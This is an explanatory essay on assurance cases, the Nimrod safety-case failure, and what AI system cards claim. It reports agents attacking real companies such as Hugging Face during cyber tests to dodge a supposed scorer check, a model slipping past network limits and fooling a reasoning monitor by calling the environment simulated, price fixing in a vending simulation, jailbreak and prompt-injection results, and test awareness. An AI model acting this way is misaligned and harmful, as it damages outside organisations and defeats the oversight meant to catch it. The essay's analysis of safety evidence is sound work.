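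The agents had held off submitting those flags because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They had got this idea from the paper describing the test, and they attacked a real company partly to get around the supposed check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may be rare in ordinary use, but it occurred more than once in OpenAI's research environment. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May. After OpenAI erased the old board, agents created two new ones within about two days of the restart, and the main one was started independently of the other.

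The best-supported explanation is therefore that the infrastructure and the models' behaviour were both at fault. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face and the companies that Claude attacked, and better-behaved models would have done much less damage when isolation failed. Isolation is the more practical fault to fix first, because a company can check a network connection before a test, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable model will stay within its limits.

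### The safeguards that were switched off

Both companies stress that the models in these tests lacked protections that the customer versions have. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, its usual ChatGPT instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked its three main incidents.

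These results are a good reason not to assume that ordinary customers face the same danger. Wijk and colleagues did not test OpenAI's classifiers, but they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The results are weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined agent. Checking a classifier against a recorded attack is a static test, because the agent can't respond when the classifier blocks it, but OpenAI's agents repeatedly found new routes when old ones closed. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, since one agent can find credentials and share them with all the others.

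Some safeguards also share a weakness with the model they monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation and judged that nobody was being harmed. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

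The missing safeguards also do not make the tests safe. Hugging Face was not a customer using an unprotected model, and it had not agreed to take part in an experiment. A claim that OpenAI's products are safe would be too narrow for outsiders like Hugging Face unless it also covered the company's internal tests.

Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers to outside organisations in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. Someone who read that production safeguards would have stopped the incidents might wrongly assume that those safeguards protect every Claude model in use. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing separate guidance for its Mythos 5 partners.

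## How assurance cases turn partial evidence into a safety claim

OpenAI and Anthropic relied on isolation to protect outsiders from their cyber tests. But "each agent runs in a sealed container" supports "the test can't harm anyone outside" only if several other statements are true, for instance that the agent can't get out through a shared service. Engineers who write an assurance case have to write those statements down so someone else can check them.

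### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. The argument explains why those facts are a good reason to accept the claim. The context is the setting in which the claim should hold.

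Suppose the claim is that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. The evidence is a record of a 50-tonne lorry crossing it. The argument is that a bridge that holds a heavier load will hold a lighter one. The context is that lorries cross one at a time and the bridge stays in its present condition.

Most safety standards essentially specify only the evidence that a company must produce. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report by John Rushby and others, the main novelty of an assurance case is the explicit argument it adds. Buyers who read a Common Criteria certificate have to supply that argument themselves.

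Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

### From two true statements to "safe to deploy"

The retailer wants to keep using its email assistant after the June update. It has two pieces of evidence: the assistant runs in a sandbox, and the March version passed a red-team test.

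"Safe to deploy" is too vague to argue for, so the retailer claims more specifically that, from July to September, the June version will not cause unacceptable harm to customers or the retailer while reading customers' email and issuing refunds. The retailer will accept up to £3,000 a month in fraudulent refunds but no leak of private data.

The table lists the further claims that the argument needs, with the scope error that someone makes by assuming each one without checking.

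| Further claim | Scope error |
|---|---|
| **Starting from the sandbox** | |
| The sandbox is on, with the intended settings, on the live servers | Conditions |
| None of the assistant's tools run outside it | Boundary |
| No attacker will get out through a flaw in it or in a service it can reach | Threats |
| The assistant can't do unacceptable harm through its permitted connections | Property |
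| **Starting from the red-team test** | |
| The June version resists attacks as well as the March version did | Date |
| Real accounts behave like the test accounts | Conditions |
| The assistant resists hostile emails as well as hostile chat messages | Boundary |
| Attackers who adapt will succeed no more often than the testers did | Threats |
| The failure rate that the test leaves open would cause only acceptable losses | Property |
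| **Joining the two** | |
| The retailer has considered every serious harm, including harm to honest customers | Property |
| No single cause can defeat several protections at once | Threats |
| Other software and staff won't turn the assistant's mistakes into serious harm | Boundary |
| The people who bear the remaining risk would find it acceptable | Property |
| Someone will notice and act if any of these claims stops being true | Conditions and date |

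Another engineer might divide the argument differently, and no list is guaranteed to be complete, but this one is enough to show the fault behind the £900 refund. The stranger's email did harm through permitted connections, and the retailer had no evidence that the assistant could not be misused that way.

Some of these claims take much more work to support than others. An engineer can check the sandbox settings in an hour. Testing the June version against hostile emails might take weeks, and making the refund connection safe probably requires a redesign.

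The claim about acceptable losses rests on sound arithmetic but is missing a step. The March test left open a failure rate of up to 0.75%. If the retailer receives 200 hostile messages a month, that rate means at most about 1.5 fraudulent refunds on average, or £1,350, which is well within the limit. But the test used chat messages sent to an older version, and the argument doesn't show that the same rate applies to emails sent to the current one. If adaptive emails succeed 10% of the time, the expected monthly loss is £18,000.

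Small doubts also add up. If the retailer is 95% sure of each of the 14 claims, and they are independent, the chance that all are true is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

Without assuming that the claims are independent, the retailer can be sure only that the chance of all 14 being true is at least 30%, because a 5% chance of error in each could add up to 70%. If any claim is false, the retailer hasn't shown that the assistant is safe, though that doesn't prove the assistant is dangerous.

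### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that had overflowed, entered a compartment in the fuselage and touched a hot pipe.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the RAF Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000.

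*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The Ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

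The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several errors in the case. The case relied on a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist in that compartment. It assumed that the pipe was hot only while the engines started, but crews routinely used the pipe throughout the flight. It also relied on the pipe's insulation, which had gaps and was in poor condition in places. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet was having about one such leak a fortnight.

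Several of these are errors about conditions and date, and the assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" contains another. Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but much of it came from when the aircraft were younger and less heavily used. BAE's predecessor did not fit permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment until about 1989, and Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, dates the fleet's heavier use to the late 1990s.

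In the most likely version of the accident, the overflow valve and the hot pipe both worked as designed, and the danger came from where they were placed relative to each other.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls them "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. Few of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had known that the original case existed. He also agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two York University engineers, that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe.

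### Fallacies in three published safety cases

A safety case can contain bad reasoning even when its authors take the work seriously. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and analysed three that people could follow without expert knowledge of the field. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, marked reasoning they thought faulty, then agreed on which comments identified real fallacies.

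| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Fallacies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

A fallacy that both reviewers marked counts once in the totals. The reviewers later decided that one of the three comments on the waste store was about valid reasoning.

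In the case for flying aircraft closer together, the most common fault was evidence that did not support the claim it was meant to support. For example, the writers claimed to have sufficient evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid, but three of their four supporting statements established only that someone had specified parts of the training.

One of the two arguments in the whole-airspace case was that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. Both reviewers marked this as a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. Neither argument considered what might happen when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

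Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies that safety engineers should look for. One, arguing from ignorance, is relevant to red-team tests. A company commits it by citing a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. The company avoids the fallacy if it can point to a sufficiently thorough search that found no such evidence.

Three cases are too few to show how common such faults are, and both airspace cases were preliminary. The researchers also judged only the arguments, and a system may be safe even if the case for it is badly argued.

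### Whether reviewers notice the faults

The two reviewers often disagreed. In the case for letting aircraft fly closer together, they agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies, partly because reviewer A stopped marking repeated errors after the first few, while reviewer B marked every instance. But they also each found two examples of misleading language, and none of them matched.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies the reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B found four of the ten fallacies that reviewer A found, or 40%. If B's eight fallacies were also 40% of the total, there were about 20. The reviewers found 14 between them, so they missed about six. This estimate assumes that every fallacy was equally easy to notice, which is doubtful because only reviewer A found any irrelevant premises. More encouragingly, both reviewers found the two errors of composition.

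Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers, some using the list and some not, would review arguments containing deliberately inserted fallacies. No results from these trials appear to be public, so most of what we know about reviewers comes from interviews and experience.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, all of whom used review to gain confidence in a case. Some contrasted reviews that probe the argument with reviews that check only spelling, notation or style. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores using language models to review assurance cases, warns that human reviewers may review a document of several hundred pages only superficially. Haddon-Cave quotes a similar complaint from a witness at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, who said that auditors tended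 to follow the paperwork and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Leveson's objection

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson raised a more basic objection in 2011. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to interpret doubtful results in its favour, a form of confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have safety engineers look for ways a design could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

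The Nimrod inquiry supports the objection. Haddon-Cave described many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies and warned that GSN diagrams can become so too, because their top box already contains the desired answer. Kelly adds that a complicated, colourful diagram can make both its authors and its readers overconfident. These are judgements based on experience. Psychologists have found confirmation bias in many other settings, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it comes from the format of a safety case. A team under pressure to approve an aircraft might reason just as badly if it wrote a hazard analysis instead.

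Defenders of assurance cases have mostly replied by making the search for faults part of the method.

### Recording and resolving a defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It may suggest that a claim is false, that a piece of evidence is unreliable, or that accurate evidence doesn't support the claim. For instance, "a stranger can trigger a refund" casts doubt on a claim, "the testers' log is incomplete" on a piece of evidence, and "the testers sent no emails" on the inference from a chat test that found no problems to a claim about email.

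An engineer records a defeater beside the part of the case it casts doubt on, with the reason for the doubt and the evidence that would settle it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a method for describing and managing these records. At the retailer, the entry might read: "The March test covered only chat. The assistant may obey instructions in emails. Test the June version with adaptive hostile emails before deployment. Owner: head of payments. Status: open."

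The retailer could then run that test. If the attacks fail, the retailer can use the result to refute the defeater. Someone else may challenge the new evidence, perhaps because the testers were inexperienced, and the retailer would have to answer that doubt too. If the attacks succeed, the retailer could change the system so that a clerk must approve every refund, or narrow its claim to an assistant that can't issue refunds at all. It could also accept the risk, but it should then record the likely loss and who accepted the risk.

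Eliminative argumentation, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, treats confidence in a claim as growing when engineers eliminate reasons for doubting it, called defeaters. A team might report that it has eliminated 12 of 15 defeaters, which is easy to misread as an 80% probability that the claim is true. The count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one and leaves out any that nobody thought of. BAE Systems had closed 60% of the Nimrod aircraft's hazards, but the fire hazard was among the remaining 40%.

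The Nimrod also shows that recording doubts is not enough, since the reports listed the fire hazard as open and people approved the safety case anyway. Searching for defeaters answers Leveson's objection only if the search is genuine and someone outside the team can reject a weak answer. Kelly similarly argues that a safety case needs a skilled critic as much as a skilled author, and that organisations often forget the critic.

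### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), Rushby argues that a convincing argument must be indefeasible, meaning that the people making it have considered possible objections so thoroughly that no realistic new information would overturn it.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses a case from four perspectives. One is logical soundness, which requires the smaller claims, if true, to be enough to establish the larger one. Whoever divides a claim must also justify the division. If the retailer divides "the assistant is safe" into "the sandbox is secure" and "the test was clean", no such justification exists, and the gap between those two claims and the larger one becomes visible.

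The second perspective is probability. A piece of evidence should distinguish between a true claim and a false one, and philosophers have proposed several ways to measure how well it does so. One, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, subtracts the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false from the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, then divides by the sum of the two. The result ranges from −1 to +1. For a test that 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones pass, a pass scores

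(0.95 − 0.60) / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.23.

If only 5% of unsafe systems passed, it would score 0.90.

The remaining two perspectives are dialectical examination, in which critics attack the case with defeaters, and residual risks, which are the doubts that remain afterward. A reader who saw only a high probability could miss a serious remaining doubt.

In slides from a talk, Rushby (2017) describes how the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. They altered the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a case as a collection of evidence and ignoring its logic.

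### Safety cases for advanced AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and researchers have published sketches of such cases for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues, who work in conventional safety engineering, think that much of this work uses the term "safety case" without following the method. In one published sketch, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

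Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that start when a model is finished. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has a much weaker case. They also fear that another proposal, which would divide the work into separate pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", would leave nobody examining how the stages of development affect one another.

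AI developers have a partial excuse because they can't write a specification for a model and build to it. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Companies that build on another firm's model also risk the supplier updating it without notice. The retailer's safety case could then describe an assistant that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues propose connecting a case to live measurements, so that a change in the system prompts someone to revisit the claims.

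Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate OpenAI's July incident, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. He worries about their effect on people's thinking and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides want to avoid documents written only to justify a decision already made.

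In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend focusing on the deployed system and its use. Because nobody knows exactly how a large model works, they would treat it as untrusted and check its outputs from outside. They also want assurance cases for whole systems to supplement the reports that developers publish about their models. Their paper is a short opinion piece and does not test this approach.

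*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is one of the few detailed outside reviews of an assurance case. Google DeepMind had argued that a model was not capable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want. The reviewers report working through every element of the argument. Two of them each took one branch, listed its defeaters and then criticised the other's work. The team found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, unresolved defeaters and steps without a stated justification.

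A reader could easily overlook an incomplete main claim by filling the gap with whatever system and setting they have in mind. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find such problems when a developer publishes its argument. It doesn't show that the model was dangerous, or how many faults the reviewers missed.

### Recording what the decision maker understands

Even a well-argued safety case is little use if the person who approves the system hasn't understood it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that approval without understanding is becoming more likely. People once had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it, but AI can now produce a coherent document that no human has thought through, and decision makers have less time to read it.

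Under the proposal, decision makers would write a personal statement claiming that they understand enough to make the decision, and support that claim with evidence. The statement covers the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice of how to frame that decision. Decision makers should be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. They would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

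Asking people to predict what a safeguard would do could expose a scope error before it costs any money. For example, someone might ask the retailer's manager what would happen if a stranger's email contained a fake refund approval. A manager who answers that the sandbox would stop the refund has misunderstood what the sandbox covers.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. They began with DeepMind's scheming case as evidence about one component, then had to work out what else the company needed. One difficulty was that the model might become more capable during the period the claim covered. Another was that withdrawing the model would not remove faulty code from robots customers already had. The exercise led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument.

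They also found that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, but leading AI developers don't currently supply them. The retailer would therefore have to base its safety argument on whatever its supplier publishes.

The team devised tests of a decision maker's understanding but had not yet tried them. A written statement could also become a formality, like QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod reports, unless someone else runs the tests and can delay the decision when the answers are poor.

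### Whether these methods reduce over-reading

There is little evidence of how well safety cases work, even after decades of use. *Safety Cases* (2020), by Ibrahim Habli and others, examines which needs safety cases are supposed to meet, how they might meet them, and how researchers could find out whether they do. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod failings in its guide for inspectors. That is a sensible use of experience, but it doesn't show whether inspectors now catch more faults.

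No published experiment appears to show that assurance cases, defeaters or Assurance 2.0 make people less likely to mistake a partial guarantee for proof that a whole system is safe. Accident records would be hard to interpret. For example, British offshore operators had to produce safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but the industry probably changed many other practices after the disaster too.

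There is better evidence for the more modest benefit that writing an argument down lets others find specific faults in it, as reviewers did with the arguments about European airspace and DeepMind's model. But finding a fault may not change the decision. An experiment could test both by giving managers the same evidence about a system, with or without a written argument and a list of open defeaters, and asking whether they would deploy it.

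## What AI system cards claim and what their evidence supports

The retailer's assistant runs on another company's model, so the retailer's safety argument depends partly on that company's report on the model, called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages, and few buyers read a whole card. Most people see only the summary, the launch announcement or a news story, each of which can leave out some of the limits on a result.

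Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

### Fable 5's jailbreak tests

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Before launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks. It was most worried about a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock most or all cyber tasks.

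In a public contest, red-teamers made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic estimates that this took around 1,000 hours. The red-teamers found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on single tasks. In a private contest against Fable 5 itself, all 2,000 attempts failed. Anthropic says the participants couldn't run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

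Britain's AISI had more success. Within a few hours, it found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions on subjects such as exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

The card's summary describes breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In the launch announcement's discussion of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reported "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", but the main text doesn't mention that the red-teamers spent those hours on an older model.

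Anthropic did keep some limits in the announcement, telling readers that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak and that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible. But it left out AISI's success with single questions and reported only a more reassuring result, that another partner had tried 30 published jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers to single requests. Both results can be true, because the other partner used a fixed set of attacks while AISI's testers adapted theirs.

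The announcement also opens by calling Fable 5 a model that Anthropic has "made safe for general use". That is close to claiming that the whole system is safe, and is much broader than anything a jailbreak contest can establish. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, gives a more careful account that includes Anthropic's caveat that the precautions are not perfect.

Anthropic could have given the missing limits in one sentence, saying that outsiders found no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours of attacks on an older model with similar safeguards, but that government testers made progress towards one on Fable 5 in about two days.

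### Prompt injection in a web browser

The card's summary omits one poor result. Its paragraph on prompt injection highlights a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, on which Mythos 5 had the best score yet. An attacker who made 100 attempts had a 4.8% chance of success, compared with 9.6% against Opus 4.8. The benchmark uses attacks that had already worked on several models, and Anthropic warns later in the card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

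Anthropic therefore ran adaptive tests in three settings. The summary mentions two, coding and general computer use, where Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. The third setting was a web browser, and the table shows how often the hostile instructions the model saw there succeeded.

| Model, with extended reasoning | No safeguards | Safeguards in use at launch | Updated safeguards |
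|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

With the safeguards in use at launch, the attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. At least one attack worked in 25 of the 129 scenarios. Yet the card's introduction to these tests describes Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's core, as Anthropic's most robust generally available model. That description may be fair on average across the three settings, but the older Opus 4.8 would have better protected a customer who wanted an agent to browse the web.

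Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response to this result and planned to add them to its products. No attack succeeded against them in 129 scenarios, which is encouraging, though attackers who had time to study the update might do better. By the rule of three, the failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%.

### OpenAI's "most aligned model"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, calling it "our most aligned model" and telling customers they could delegate tasks to it "with greater confidence". Part of the evidence was a new test informed by the July attack on Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

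The 0% result is a big improvement on a failure that had just caused real harm. But OpenAI mentions missing safeguards only for Sol, so it is unclear whether Astra had safeguards during the test. The result is also weaker evidence if the test had few cases. And because OpenAI designed the test after the attack, it is better evidence against a repeat than against a new kind of failure.

OpenAI discusses two further limits in Astra's system card. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, restricts what the alignment results can show. Astra is also less monitorable than Sol, meaning that people and programs have more trouble detecting misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. In response, OpenAI extended its misbehaviour monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools.

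Lower monitorability makes some favourable results harder to interpret. In a shorter safety overview, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved about half as often, but if the monitor relied on Astra's reasoning, it may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

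OpenAI's own overview repeats the warning about monitorability, and the press reported it too. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) continues "and admits it is better at hiding". *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) set the claim of better alignment beside researchers' apparent loss of visibility into the model's reasoning. These reports may overstate the problem, because "hiding" suggests an intention, and a model's reasoning can become harder to read without one.

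Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported the monitoring problem directly beneath that title, so a reader who stopped at the headline could miss it. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever" and said it set "a new standard" for safety. The first phrase only compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier models, so it could be true of a model that is still dangerous. The second is easier to mistake for a claim that the whole system is safe.

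OpenAI also widened one of its claims about the Hugging Face attack. In its technical report, it wrote that a model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs it checked. In a post before Astra's launch, OpenAI wrote that it believed its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the incident. That could be right, since blocking a few early actions might have been enough, but the evidence was retrospective testing, which has the weaknesses of any static test.

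### Mythos 5 before and after the incidents

In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low". Much of the evidence came from an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions. In each session, one AI model put Mythos 5 in a simulated situation and another scored its behaviour.

The card also reports that Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.8, and sometimes probed the limits of its sandbox when the task didn't require it. In one internal session, Mythos 5 got around a network restriction after writing that doing so could count as evading security controls.

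Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against other AI models. Fable 5 described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed fixing prices with its competitors. It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were simulated.

By September, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real organisations during a test while its outputs kept describing the environment as simulated. Anthropic then wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditing had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. The incident happened in a kind of test that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so the transcript of the incident may already have existed when the system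 card came out.

The September statement doesn't make the June measurements wrong, because they were averages over the situations Anthropic had tried. But Anthropic had concluded from them and other evidence that it was "fairly confident in our ability to test Mythos 5 for major alignment issues", and that conclusion failed. Anthropic was confident partly because earlier models had behaved after release much as the tests predicted. The people who assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had also relied on a good record from different conditions.

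The tests also had too little influence on Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5, where they might have helped. Training for the first version included exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of trying to get past it. The second version was trained without them and scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In September, Anthropic called leaving out the exercises a mistake that had probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

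The June card contains a hint of this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many internal staff discussions and asked whether the alignment section was a fair summary. Mythos Preview replied that it was, but that some of the regressions were expected consequences of decisions to improve the model in other ways, and that the section left out the reasoning behind those decisions. That may refer to the choice between the two versions. Publishing the review was unusually open, but an AI model from the same company is not an independent reviewer, and Anthropic thought the review's tone was a little too positive.

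The incidents changed how Anthropic wrote about its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In their September system card, Anthropic refers to its "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures. It has also added the missing kind of cyber exercise to its pre-release tests and is adapting others to cover impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs with thousands of steps.

### Models that recognise tests

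In one of Anthropic's tests, a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin was about to go out at ten times the normal dose, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves outside tests.

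To measure how strongly Mythos 5 suspected a test, Anthropic counted how often the model mentioned being tested, asked it afterwards how likely it was that the situation was artificial, and used two methods to look for signs of suspicion in its internal activity. Several measures showed significant suspicion, and scenarios based on real work sessions raised the least. But the measures agreed only weakly, so they may capture different things or contain a lot of noise.

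Anthropic then weakened patterns of internal activity associated with suspicion, to see whether Mythos 5 would behave worse. Of the three patterns it tried, only one had a clear effect. Weakening it made the model mention tests less often and misbehave modestly more, for example by accepting an authorisation that it couldn't verify. In its reasoning, the model often still noticed the problem, but it went ahead anyway. Weakening some unrelated patterns affected misbehaviour by a similar amount, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from reduced suspicion.

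Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to be hiding extreme misbehaviour "in the kinds of setting that our testing focuses on". This conclusion was carefully limited, and the July disclosures concerned a kind of setting the tests hadn't covered.

If a model doesn't mention that it might be in a test, that is only weak evidence that it can't tell. Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility in AISI's main test, but when the testers asked it to distinguish real deployment records from artificial copies, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. AISI concluded that it couldn't be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use.

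The Mythos 5 incident suggests that a model can behave worse in a test than in real use if it decides that nothing it does in the test matters. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when tested. Developers can't correct a score for this kind of error until they know whether it makes the model look better or worse than it is.

### What studies of AI disclosures found

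In 2025, critics often complained that AI developers published test scores without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checked them against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM lists the details outsiders need to judge a result, such as the number of questions and how well human experts do on them.

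Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. For instance, no report stated what result would prove its conclusion wrong, which makes the conclusion hard to challenge.

Missing details can change what a reader learns about a model. Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the company's earlier models but not with people, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

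In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about laboratory problems in virology that asked for a single correct answer. On a harder version that asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between the two models.

These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so they aren't typical of the industry. The study also measured how well companies reported their tests, not how dangerous the models were.

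Mahule's 2026 study, *From Claims to Compliance*, covered a much wider range of documents. It rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford University project that compares models, so the percentages don't describe the long cards that Anthropic and OpenAI write. A claim may also be true even if it is unsubstantiated. The study's uncertainty range for the main figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, is about what one would expect if all 412 claims were independent. Claims in the same document probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is likely larger.

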